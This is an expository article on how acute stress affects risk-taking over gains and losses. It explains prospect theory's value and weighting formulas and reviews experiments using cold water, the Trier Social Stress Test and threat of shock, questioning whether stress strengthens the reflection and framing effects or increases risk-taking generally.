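# Acute stress and risk preferences in gains and losses

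## Gains, losses and the stress response

Acute stress is the response of body and mind to a threat or demand, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. Surgeons, traders and pilots make risky choices in that state, and psychologists and economists study how it affects those choices. They usually put volunteers under stress in a laboratory, offer them gambles for money, and compare their choices with those of volunteers who went through a harmless procedure.

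The results conflict, and researchers have drawn four conclusions from them. Some hold that stress strengthens people's usual tendency to be cautious when they stand to gain and bold when they stand to lose. Others think stress makes people bolder in general. A third group thinks cortisol, a hormone released under stress, makes people cautious, and a fourth concludes that stress doesn't change risk preferences. The disagreement also matters for decisions about whether to go ahead with something dangerous or wait, since one person may describe waiting as losing a race while another describes going ahead as risking a catastrophe.

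### A sure amount or a gamble

Suppose a person can take $50 for certain, or toss a coin and receive $100 for heads and nothing for tails. Both options have an expected value of $50, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A person who prefers the sure $50 is risk averse, one who prefers the coin toss is risk seeking, and one who has no preference is risk neutral.

A person's degree of risk aversion can be measured by the cash equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) worked out cash equivalents for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford from long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. The median for an even chance of winning $100 was $36, so the typical student would have given up $14 of the gamble's $50 average return to avoid the uncertainty.

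When the same amounts are losses, the person must choose between paying $50 for certain and tossing a coin to pay either $100 or nothing. In the same group, the median cash equivalent for an even chance of losing $100 was −$42. The typical student therefore found the gamble as bad as a sure loss of $42 and preferred it to a sure loss of $50.

An earlier experiment shows the same reversal in a larger group, and shows that it can cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions on one sheet. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, although the gamble was worth $250 on average. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75%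 chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better in either outcome. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

### Reflection and framing

People who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses of the same size, a reversal psychologists call the reflection effect. The outcomes in this effect differ, since winning $100 and losing $100 leave a person with different amounts of money. In the framing effect, people's choices change when the outcomes stay the same and only their description changes.

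The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, also from 1981. Participants read that an unusual disease will probably kill 600 people and that two programmes are available against it. One group of 152 read about lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people; the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die; the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, and 78% chose the gamble. Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and the two gambles are also identical.

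Tversky and Kahneman explain the result in two steps. First, the wording shifts the reference point, the state from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. Readers told about lives saved tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while readers told about people dying tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Second, people tend to avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses. A person could therefore show the reflection effect without the framing effect. Someone who translates every description into the same final number of survivors would not be affected by the wording, but might still gamble over real losses and play safe over real gains.

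Researchers have often confused reflection effects with framing effects. Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article that had made this mistake and added that the evidence for both effects was more variable than readers might have gathered. The same confusion appears in research on stress. In *Stress effects on framed decisions*, Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013) had some participants play a dice game in which they could only win, and others a version in which they could only lose, with different amounts and odds. They call the difference between the versions a framing effect, but it is a difference between the gain domain, where all outcomes are above the reference point, and the loss domain, where all are below it. Stress could change how people respond to real losses without making them more easily influenced by wording. Testing whether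 it increases the influence of wording requires keeping the outcomes fixed and changing only the description.

Both effects have held up rather well as statements about averages. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 choice problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, though with some weakening. For the 1981 article, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, FORRT's replication atlas lists four repetitions, all successful. The psychologist David Mandel argued that the disease problem depends on a quirk of language. In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem to test his claim and concluded that the effect is robust to precise wording.

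The reversal is less consistent in other data. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a registered replication, 84% of participants avoided risk in the gain version of a Tversky and Kahneman problem, and a majority (56%) still avoided it in the loss version. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* classified participants by their risk attitude in each domain and found that only 52.9% on one measure, and 61.5% on another, fitted the pattern that the reflection effect predicts. Because this pattern already varies from person to person, an experimenter needs a large group to detect a change under stress.

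### Prospect theory in numbers

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of why people choose in this way. They published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992, and most research on stress and risk borrows its terms. In the older theory of expected utility, a person weighs the usefulness of each final outcome by its probability. Prospect theory replaces final outcomes with gains and losses from a reference point, and probabilities with decision weights. The value v of a gain or loss x is, with the median figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

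v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count for slightly less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. This favours the sure amount for gains, because $100 is worth less than twice as much as $50, and the gamble for losses, because losing $100 is less than twice as bad as losing $50. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

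The decision weight w of a probability p comes from a second formula:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which is called probability weighting. A 5% chance of a gain counts for about 13%, and a 95% chance for about 79%. For losses the weights are about 11% and 85%. The value of a simple gamble, with one prize and otherwise nothing, is the value of the prize multiplied by the weight of its probability. For gambles with several prizes, the 1992 version applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.

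The coin toss is a good check on the formulas. A sure $50 has a value of 50^0.88, or about 31.3. The $100 prize has a value of 57.5 and its even chance a weight of 0.42, so the gamble is worth 24.2, less than the sure amount. For losses, paying $50 for certain has a value of −70.4, while the toss has a value of 0.45 × −129.5, or −58.8, which makes the toss the better option. The formulas give cash equivalents of about $37 for the toss over gains and −$41 for the toss over losses, close to the medians of $36 and −$42 from the actual choices.

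When every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options and cancels out, so loss aversion cannot explain why anyone prefers one losing option to another. Loss aversion affects choices only in mixed gambles, where a person may either win or lose. The students in 1992 accepted an even chance of losing $100 only when the possible gain reached $202. If a stressed participant turns down such a bet, the cause may be dislike of risk, loss aversion or a mistake, and the number of gambles accepted does not show which.

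The parameters also deserve some caution because they are medians from 25 people whose answers were not very consistent. When these people valued the same gambles again days later, their two sets of cash equivalents had an average correlation of only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman say that the weighting formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but that below this range people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it.

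### Likely losses and unlikely ones

People tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses when probabilities are moderate or high. At low probabilities, both preferences reverse. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and their median cash equivalents for gambles with a single outcome of $100 show all four parts.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Attitude |
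|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Avoids risk |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks risk |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeks risk |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids risk |

The last two rows describe the buyer of a lottery ticket and the buyer of insurance. Both give the small probability too much weight, and this affects their choice more than the slight curvature of the value function does. Across all the gambles, participants made the risk-seeking choice 87% of the time for likely losses and 20% of the time for unlikely ones, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern.

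Preferences reverse in a similar way when the outcomes are human lives instead of dollars. In another 1981 question about an epidemic, most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble loses 80 lives on average. When Tversky and Kahneman cut both probabilities to a tenth, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. They restored the first preference by changing only the wording. They told respondents that lives were in danger only if the disease came from a particular virus, which had a probability of 10%, and described the options in that event as a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall odds were still 10% and 8%, but respondents chose as though the loss of 75 lives were certain.

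The effect of stake size is harder to study, because laboratories can seldom afford large stakes. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income. Even these students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average. But they showed little risk aversion over likely gains, perhaps because the experimenters had asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than cash equivalents derived from choices. Tversky and Kahneman discuss no comparable experiment with losses, and in their 1992 article they predict caution over unlikely losses only "provided the outcomes are not extreme".

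That proviso leaves a gap for catastrophes, which are both unlikely and extreme. Experiments on stress do little to fill it. In the loss version of their dice game, Pabst and colleagues offered chances of losing that ranged from one in three to five in six, a range in which people usually gamble to avoid a loss.

### The fast and the slow stress response

The body responds to a threat through two systems that act at different speeds. The faster one is the sympathetic nervous system. Within seconds, its nerves release noradrenaline, the heart beats faster and blood pressure rises. Most of these effects fade within minutes once the threat has passed.

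The slow stress system is the HPA axis, named after the hypothalamus, the pituitary gland and the adrenal glands. The hypothalamus sends a hormone to the pituitary, which then releases a second hormone into the blood. That hormone prompts the adrenal glands to make cortisol. Each step takes time, so cortisol in saliva peaks about 20 to 45 minutes after the stressor begins.

People who make a decision two minutes after a stressor starts therefore have high noradrenaline and almost unchanged cortisol. Half an hour after the start, if the stressor was short, their heart rate has settled and cortisol is near its peak. Testing only at the earlier time cannot show the effect of cortisol, and testing only at the later time may miss the effect of noradrenaline. Pabst and colleagues note that participants in an earlier experiment chose right after a cold-water stressor, too soon for any rise in cortisol.

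Papers do not always measure time from the same point, such as the start or end of the stressor, which makes them hard to compare. Pabst and colleagues used a 15-minute stressor and took saliva samples one minute before it began and 1, 10 and 20 minutes after it ended. Cortisol was already higher in the stressed group than in the control group one minute after the stressor ended. Participants started the dice game 10 minutes after the stressor ended, or about 25 minutes after it began, when cortisol was near its peak. For the fast system, the researchers measured alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme that is an indirect marker of noradrenaline, and it rose only in the stressed group.

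The effect of stress on people's choices may depend on the time since the stressor, which is physiologically plausible but unproven. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, cite an experiment with 40 participants in which the stressed group chose more cautiously than the control group 5 and 18 minutes after the stressor, and more riskily after 28 minutes. This pattern would fit two systems with different effects, but the experiment was small. Parslow and Rose also cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many experiments, in which Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand proposed timing as an explanation for the conflicting results but found no statistically significant support for it.

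### How experimenters produce stress

The standard method of inducing acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. In the version Pabst and colleagues used, participants had some time to prepare, then gave a five-minute free speech and did five minutes of mental arithmetic in front of a reserved panel of one man and one woman. They believed that a camera was recording them for later analysis. Members of the control group spoke and did easier sums alone in a room, with no panel. In the group version that Parslow and Rose used, several participants went through the procedure together, and the speech was a mock job interview.

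The test reliably raises cortisol but causes only modest distress. In the dice experiment, stressed participants' scores on a scale of negative feelings from 10 to 50 rose from 13.0 before the test to 18.6 after it, while the control group's scores barely changed. Cortisol also rises more in some people than in others, so some researchers separately analyze cortisol responders, the participants whose cortisol rises past a set threshold. This is reasonable, but membership in this group is not random, so responders may differ from other people in more than their cortisol.

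In the cold pressor test, the participant holds a hand or an arm in ice-cold water. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) used water of 0 to 4 °C up to the elbow for three minutes, and lukewarm water of 30 to 32 °C for the control condition. The test is cheap and quick, but researchers disagree about whether it raises cortisol. Parslow and Rose write that the plain version activates the sympathetic nervous system without triggering a cortisol response, and that cortisol rises more when the experimenter also watches and films the participant. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used the plain version, yet found significantly higher cortisol than in the control condition just before and just after the gambling task. Their measurements are stronger evidence here than the general statement, and suggest that researchers need saliva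 samples to know whether the test raised cortisol in a given study.

A third method makes participants anticipate an electric shock. The experimenter attaches electrodes to their skin and tells them that a shock may come at any moment during some parts of the session but cannot come during others. Each participant makes decisions both under threat and in safety, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Participants also decide during the stressful period rather than after it. Because each period of threat is usually short, this method mainly shows the effects of the fast system, and its findings may not apply to decisions made half an hour later.

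### The gambles, and what they measure

Experimenters have to choose a task as well as a stressor, and the tasks differ more than the shared label "risk taking" suggests. The 16 experiments that Parslow and Rose list used lotteries, dice, balloons and a trading game, with 26 to 352 participants each.

| Task | Are the odds known? | Can participants learn from feedback? | Does the risky option pay worse on average? |
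|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries and price lists | Yes | No, the odds are given | Depends on the amounts |
| Game of Dice Task | Yes, from the faces of the die | They can adjust their strategy | Yes |
| Balloon Analogue Risk Task | No | Yes | Only after many pumps |
| Iowa Gambling Task | No | Yes | Yes |

Lottery tasks most closely resemble the choices on which prospect theory was based. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues gave each participant 150 choices per day between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In 120 of these choices, the gamble could result in a gain or a loss and the sure amount was zero. In the other 30, all amounts were gains or zero. Participants saw the result after each choice but could not learn anything from it because the odds never changed.

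Parslow and Rose gave 194 participants a price list, an ordered series of choices between two lotteries. Each row offered a pair of coin tosses. The left-hand toss had the same prizes in every row, while the right-hand toss had a prize for tails that grew from one row to the next. A participant with steady preferences starts on the left and switches to the right once, at the row where the larger prize makes up for the greater risk. An earlier switch indicates a greater willingness to take risks. A participant who later switches back to the left has rejected the right-hand toss just after it improved, and must have made a mistake. The list therefore provides a simple count of errors as well as a measure of risk attitude.

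In the Game of Dice Task, participants bet on a single number of a die or on a combination of two, three or four numbers. They play 18 rounds and see the result and their balance after each throw. A single number wins least often and pays most. In the original game, a correct guess wins money and a wrong one loses it, so loss aversion can affect choices. Pabst and colleagues therefore used separate versions for gains and losses. In the gain version, a single number paid €600 one time in six, worth €100 on average, while four numbers paid €300 four times in six, worth €200. In the loss version, a single number lost €120 five times in six, or €100 on average, while four numbers lost €600 two times in six, or €200 on average. The cautious choice in the loss version is thus the single number, which makes a small loss very likely, while a bet on four numbers risks a big loss for a better chance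 of losing nothing.

In all these versions, the risky bets also have worse average outcomes than the safer ones, so Pabst and colleagues treat riskier choices in this task as poorer ones. When stress leads to more bets on single numbers, the score is the same whether participants have become fonder of risk or have stopped working out what each bet is worth.

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task has a different bias. Participants pump up a balloon on a screen, earn a little with every pump, and lose the earnings from that balloon if it bursts before they stop. They do not know when it will burst, and, as Parslow and Rose describe the task, the chance of bursting differs between balloons. Up to a point, an extra pump raises average earnings, so a timid player earns less than a moderately bold one. Pumping more under stress can therefore improve performance, whereas choosing single numbers more often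 in the dice game would count as a failure.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw cards from four decks without being told what the decks contain. Two decks bring large wins and still larger losses, and the other two bring small wins and smaller losses. Most people try all four at first, then shift towards the decks with smaller losses as the losses add up. A stressed participant who stays with the bad decks may like risk or may have learned more slowly. The odds are also unknown in the early draws, so the task reveals little about how people weigh known probabilities.

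## The view that stress strengthens the usual pattern of caution over gains and risk over losses

Some researchers think that stress exaggerates people's existing preferences, making them more cautious over gains and more willing to take risks over losses. Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado, psychologists at Rutgers University, proposed this in 2009 after an experiment with ice-cold water. They explained it with a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. They believe that people under stress fall back on "automatic, lower-level thought processes" and are less able to deliberate, according to *From Stress to Financial Mess*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the experiment.

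The explanation assumes that people's first reaction to a gamble is cautious when they may gain and bold when they may lose. Deliberation normally restrains that reaction, for example when someone works out that a risky bet is worth less on average than a safe one. Stress weakens deliberation, so people follow their first reaction more often. Berkeley and Stanford students in a 1992 study valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36 and an even chance of losing $100 at −$42. If the view is right, similar students under stress might value the first gamble at only $30 and the second at −$38. Both figures would be further from the gambles' expected values of $50 and −$50.

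The view therefore makes one prediction about gains and another about losses, and either could be true without the other.

### The cold-water experiment

According to *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017), Porcelli and Delgado's volunteers held their dominant hand in ice-cold water for two minutes and then chose between gambles. In the control condition, the water was at room temperature. Each choice was between two possible gains or two possible losses with the same expected value, one larger but less likely than the other. An 80% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of winning $20 would make such a pair, since each is worth $8 on average. Participants could therefore choose the riskier or safer gamble without giving up any money on average.

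After the cold water, participants chose the riskier gamble less often when they stood to gain and more often when they stood to lose, though the change over losses fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The main finding was that the difference in risk-taking between gains and losses widened. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, give the size of this effect as 0.487 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium.

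Robinson and colleagues also point out, as Porcelli and Delgado had themselves, that the stressful part of the session always came second, so practice could have produced the result. If people are slightly cautious over gains and slightly bold over losses, but choose erratically until they get used to the task, both tendencies will show more clearly with practice. The difference between their choices over gains and losses will then widen even if their attitude to risk stays the same. Experimenters can check for this by giving half the participants the stressful part first.

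The experiment provides little evidence about cortisol, which, as Pabst and colleagues point out, had most likely not yet risen when participants chose. Porcelli and Delgado measured only skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates sympathetic nervous system activity. If stress did cause the change in choices, it probably acted through this faster system rather than through cortisol.

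Cold water also hurts, and pain might affect choices separately. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, 107 participants chose between gambles with or without painful heat on their forearms. They took more risks over gains when they were in pain and about as many over losses. The researchers suggest that people in pain find money more attractive because it would make up for the discomfort. These participants felt the pain while choosing, whereas Porcelli and Delgado's felt it beforehand, so both results could be right. But pain itself does not seem to explain why people became more cautious over gains after the cold water.

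### More daring over losses?

Pabst and colleagues expected people to take fewer risks over losses once stress had raised their cortisol. They reasoned that stress may reduce activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and that patients with damage to this region take fewer risks over losses. They assigned 80 students, half of them women, to four groups of 20. Two groups went through the Trier Social Stress Test and two went through a non-stressful version. One stressed group and one control group then played the dice game for gains, starting with nothing, and the other two groups played it for losses, starting with €1,000.

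Unstressed players made riskier bets in the loss version than in the gain version, which is the usual pattern. Stress made no detectable difference in the gain version (p = 0.759). In the loss version, stressed players made fewer risky bets than unstressed ones (p = 0.037), the opposite of what Porcelli and Delgado's view predicts. A p-value of 0.037 means that if stress had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 4% of such experiments.

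The experiment does not establish that stress affects choices about losses but not gains. That conclusion would require a significantly larger effect of stress in the loss version than in the gain version, which statisticians call an interaction. Pabst and colleagues found no significant interaction. They do not give its p-value, but their other figures suggest it was roughly 0.2. The same figures imply that stressed players were also slightly more cautious than unstressed ones in the gain version. The data are therefore compatible with a small shift towards caution for both gains and losses, or with no effect at all.

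The bets differed in more than their risk. The last column of the table below gives each bet's value in the loss version, calculated from the prospect theory formulas with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates.

| Bet | Chance of losing | Amount lost | Expected value | Prospect theory value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5 in 6 | €120 | −€100 | −106 |
| Two numbers | 4 in 6 | €200 | −€133 | −134 |
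| Three numbers | 3 in 6 | €333 | −€166 | −169 |
| Four numbers | 2 in 6 | €600 | −€200 | −219 |

The riskier bets lose so much more on average that even someone with the typical preferences estimated in 1992, who seeks risk when losses are likely, should bet on a single number. The reflection effect at its usual strength therefore cannot explain why unstressed players made so many risky bets. Pabst and colleagues think these players looked mainly at how often they would lose, so they preferred a bet that loses two times in six to one that loses five times in six. Stress may have weakened this habit of avoiding frequent losses without changing people's attitude to risk. Someone who bets on a single number may dislike the risk of losing €600, or may only have noticed that €120 is a smaller loss.

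In their amygdala-based explanation, Pabst and colleagues suggest that stress reduced loss aversion, but loss aversion cancels out when all the bets can only lose. They also found neither a straight-line nor a curved relationship between players' cortisol and the riskiness of their bets. Cortisol may act indirectly, as they suggest, but their data do not show that it made players more cautious.

Some other evidence goes against the prediction about losses. In a 2012 experiment by Clark and colleagues, the threat of an electric shock made participants avoid risk. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, cite this as a case of greater caution over losses. Robinson and colleagues doubt that Clark's experiment is comparable with experiments on stress, because each threat lasted only 5 to 5.5 seconds. They think so short a signal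 may cause fear of immediate danger instead of the longer unease they call stress. Yamakawa and colleagues found no effect on losses in their own experiment.

The evidence that stress increases risk-taking over losses therefore consists mainly of the marginal result from 2009. Later results show either more caution or no change, and none is strong enough to establish that stress has the opposite effect.

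### More cautious over gains?

The prediction about gains has somewhat better support, most of it from Yamakawa and colleagues. They compared 14 male students at Nagoya University who had taken the Trier Social Stress Test with 12 who had read newspapers instead. All of them rested for two hours before gambling. By then, the test's effects on heart rate, adrenaline and cortisol had disappeared, so the experiment examines effects that outlast the stress response.

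Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, with gains and losses in separate blocks. The gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount in a third of the conditions, less in another third, and the same in the rest. Stressed men gambled less often than the control group only when they stood to gain and the options were equal in value.

The size of this difference is hard to judge from so few people. In the gain trials with equal options, stressed men who had just taken a sure amount gambled 27% of the time, compared with 34% in the control group. The rates were 51% and 54% after a win, and 46% and 44% after a loss. Yamakawa and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when they analyzed choices by previous outcome.

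They also report that men whose cortisol rose more during the stress test gambled less in the gain trials with equal options. They give the correlation as −0.39 and call it significant in a stress group of 12, although the group had 14 members. With 12 people, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in either direction to be significant. A correlation of 0.39 is just large enough with 26 people, the size of the whole sample, so the figure may come from both groups combined. If so, it would partly repeat the finding that the stressed group gambled less.

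The design has two other limitations. The control group did not give a speech or do arithmetic, so the groups differed in mental effort as well as stress. Yamakawa and colleagues also based their sample size on an effect reported in an earlier, small experiment. Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so samples based on their estimates are often too small. The researchers recommend repeating the work with a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions.

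Porcelli later supervised a student project that tested gains only. In that project, *Stress, Risk, and Reward in Financial Decision-Making* (Aguirre, 2013), 67 students at Rutgers University chose between a sure $25 and a gamble. One set of gambles offered a 50% chance of winning an amount from $20 to $80, and the other offered a 20% to 80% chance of winning $50. Twenty students wore a wrap of frozen gel packs around the forearm for up to three minutes just before each set of choices. Another 20 wore it once and then did a memory task for 15 minutes, to allow time for cortisol to rise. The remaining 27 wore no wrap.

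The stressed students took about as many risks as the others, whatever the timing. Aguirre suggests that stress may affect decisions about gains less readily than decisions about losses, which is the reverse of what Yamakawa and colleagues found. The result is weak evidence, however, because the wrap may not have put the students under much stress. Their cortisol did not rise significantly after the wrap, and Aguirre mentions that some gel packs may have been too warm. Nobody measured cortisol or skin conductance in the students who wore no wrap.

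Other experiments found less caution over gains, at least for a time. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) reported this in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, after putting 55 of 75 people under stress and offering all 75 paid lotteries over both gains and losses. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* reports that participants were less risk averse shortly after the stressor and became more risk averse over the following hour. Porcelli and Delgado, by contrast, had found more caution shortly after the stressor.

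Timing might explain why these results differ. Yamakawa and colleagues consider whether people swing from caution to risk taking and back to caution after a stressor. That sequence fits their own result and the experiment, described earlier, in which stressed people were more cautious after 5 and 18 minutes and bolder after 28. It does not fit people who are bold at first and cautious later. With only one small experiment at most time points, researchers can nearly always find a sequence that fits the data. They could test this better by giving one large sample the same gambles and randomly assigning people to choose at different times after the stressor.

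Stress may increase caution over gains, but this has not been confirmed. Greater caution appeared right after a cold-water stressor in one experiment, but the order of conditions was confounded. It also appeared two hours after a social stressor, but in a very small sample. Researchers who found no change or less caution used different stressors or tested at different times, so their results don't disprove the effect.

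### Same outcomes, different wording

All the experiments described so far concern the reflection effect, because their gain and loss choices had different outcomes. Robinson and colleagues tested the influence of wording directly. Their 83 participants, 49 of them women, began each trial with an imaginary sum of money, such as £50, then chose between a gamble and a sure option. The sure option was worded as either a gain or a loss, such as "keep £20" or "lose £30". Both wordings left them with £20. The gamble gave them a 40% chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60% chance of keeping nothing.

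Participants made these choices in eight blocks of 14 trials. In four blocks they knew that a shock could come at any time, and in the other four they were safe from shocks. The experimenters gave one shock in each threatening block, at a strength each person had found unpleasant but not painful. Four trials in every block had one clearly better option, to check that people were paying attention. Participants did not learn the results of their gambles, so winning or losing could not affect their later choices.

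The threat made people anxious. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their anxiety at 6 under threat and 2 in safety. The wording also clearly affected their choices. They gambled 54% of the time when the sure option mentioned a loss and 37% when it mentioned keeping money. But this gap was about the same under threat as in safety (p = 0.72). The order of the blocks made no difference, so practice does not seem to have hidden an effect of stress.

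A p-value of 0.72 shows only that the researchers failed to find an effect. Robinson and colleagues measured how strongly the data favour the absence of an effect using Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. A model in which only the wording affected choices predicted the data 7.6 times better than a model that also let stress alter the influence of wording. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now give the simpler one a probability of about 88%. The more complex model also allowed stress to make people bolder or more cautious in general, so the comparison does not test framing alone. Still, it is moderately strong evidence that this kind of stress does not amplify the framing effect.

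Robinson and colleagues calculate that their experiment was large enough to give them a 99.1% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Porcelli and Delgado had reported. They might have missed a much smaller effect, and the original estimate may well have been too high.

Robinson and colleagues' result applies most directly to mild, ongoing stress. Participants expected nothing worse than an unpleasant shock, and the researchers did not measure cortisol. They suggest that a war zone or a high-stakes workplace might affect people differently. They also note that a cold-water test usually ends before the choices begin, so it may capture recovery from stress, whereas the threat of shock continues while people choose. Researchers could test this by using the same wording task with both stressors and a social stress test.

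In their review of earlier work, Robinson and colleagues list cold water as increasing the framing effect, social stress as reducing it and the threat of shock as leaving it unchanged. Only the threat-of-shock experiment varied the wording while keeping the outcomes identical. The other experiments therefore offer no evidence that stress amplifies framing in the strict sense, and the shock experiment counts against it.

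### Is the reaction automatic?

Even if stress did widen the gap in risk taking between gains and losses, reduced deliberation might not be the reason. The best indirect support for Porcelli and Delgado's explanation comes from time pressure, which also gives people less opportunity to deliberate. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* notes that researchers have seen people take less risk over gains and more over losses when they must choose quickly. This makes it plausible that deliberation normally restrains the reflection effect, but it does not show that stress reduces deliberation when people have enough time.

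Porcelli and Delgado also draw on research about habits in their explanation. Shields et al. (2016) mention evidence that acute stress increases habitual behaviour. Porcelli (2016), in *Acute Stress Enhances Expression of Instrumentally Conditioned Financial Preferences*, adds that this may extend to financial choices when people have learned their preferences through reward. But people learn habits by repetition, so they have no learned response to an unfamiliar gamble, and the tendency to play safe over gains may have a different origin.

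Yamakawa and colleagues use their own results to argue against the habit explanation. If stressed men had avoided risk out of habit, they should have done so even when the gamble was worth more than the sure amount, but they took such gambles about as often as the control group did. In many of the gain trials, both groups took the better gamble only about two-thirds of the time, which left plenty of room for a habit of caution to lower the rate. This counts against the objection that a weak habit would show only when nothing else favours either option. The stressed men's heart rates also slowed more after they saw the results of gambles in gain trials in which the two options were worth the same, which the researchers interpret as a sign of closer attention. They conclude that stressed participants chose caution deliberately, though their small sample makes this conclusion as tentative as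 the effect itself.

The evidence from reaction times is inconclusive. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, threat of shock made participants choose faster when the wording mentioned gains, but they gambled about as often as they did without the threat. If faster choices reflected less deliberation, the wording should have influenced them more. Robinson and colleagues warn against inferring less deliberation from speed, because people may respond faster for reasons unrelated to how they decide, such as reading or moving their fingers more quickly. In the dice game, stress did not affect reaction times, and players took longer over losses than over gains, whereas Robinson and colleagues' participants chose faster when the wording mentioned losses than when it mentioned gains.

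A deeper problem is that the dual-process explanation does not specify which automatic reaction stress will strengthen. In the loss version of the dice game, a player who reacts to the chance of losing will make the risky bet, on four numbers, while one who reacts to the amount will make the cautious bet, on a single number. Neither bet requires any calculation. Pabst and colleagues suggest that stressed players became more cautious because they switched to the simpler strategy of looking only at the amounts. They also suggest the opposite, that stress led players to calculate more carefully and so to find the bets with the better expected values.

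The same explanation can therefore account for either more or less risk taking over losses, depending on what a person notices first. To test it, researchers would need to predict the automatic reaction to a set of gambles before putting anyone under stress, for instance by observing how people choose when they have very little time. Porcelli and Delgado (2017), in *Stress and Decision Making*, now describe the effects of stress on decisions as complex and as going beyond simple fight-or-flight predictions.

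## The view that acute stress pushes people towards risk

Other researchers think that stress makes people take more risks in general, because it makes rewards more attractive. Their main evidence is a 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) reports that the meta-analysis pooled 32 laboratory experiments with 1,829 participants and found that stressed people made riskier choices than unstressed ones.

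The effect was small. Stressors that people have to interpret as threatening, such as a speech in front of a panel, increased risk taking by 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. Physical stressors, such as ice-cold water, produced an increase of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Participants' sex did not significantly change the effect, though the result for the first kind of stressor was close to significant (p = 0.051).

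The type of task mattered more. Stress increased risk taking by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where riskier choices earned less on average, but by only 0.01 in all other tasks.

### A taste for risk, or poorer choices?

If stress made people like risk more, they should also take more risks when the risky option is at least as good as the safe one. The effect in those tasks is near zero, which suggests that stress may instead make people worse at finding the better option.

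In the original Game of Dice Task, for example, the risky bets lose money on average. A player who bets on a single number wins €1,000 one time in six and loses €1,000 otherwise, an average loss of €667 per throw. A bet on four numbers wins or loses only €100 and earns €33 on average. Players who stop comparing the bets carefully will choose the risky ones more often, simply because careful players hardly ever choose them.

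Suppose a person normally picks the better of two options 80% of the time, but under stress guesses at random on a quarter of the rounds. Her share of risky choices would rise from 20% to 27.5% when the risky option is the worse one, and fall from 80% to 72.5% when it is the better one. Her attitude to risk has not changed, but an experimenter who used only tasks where the risky option is worse would conclude that stress had made her more willing to take risks.

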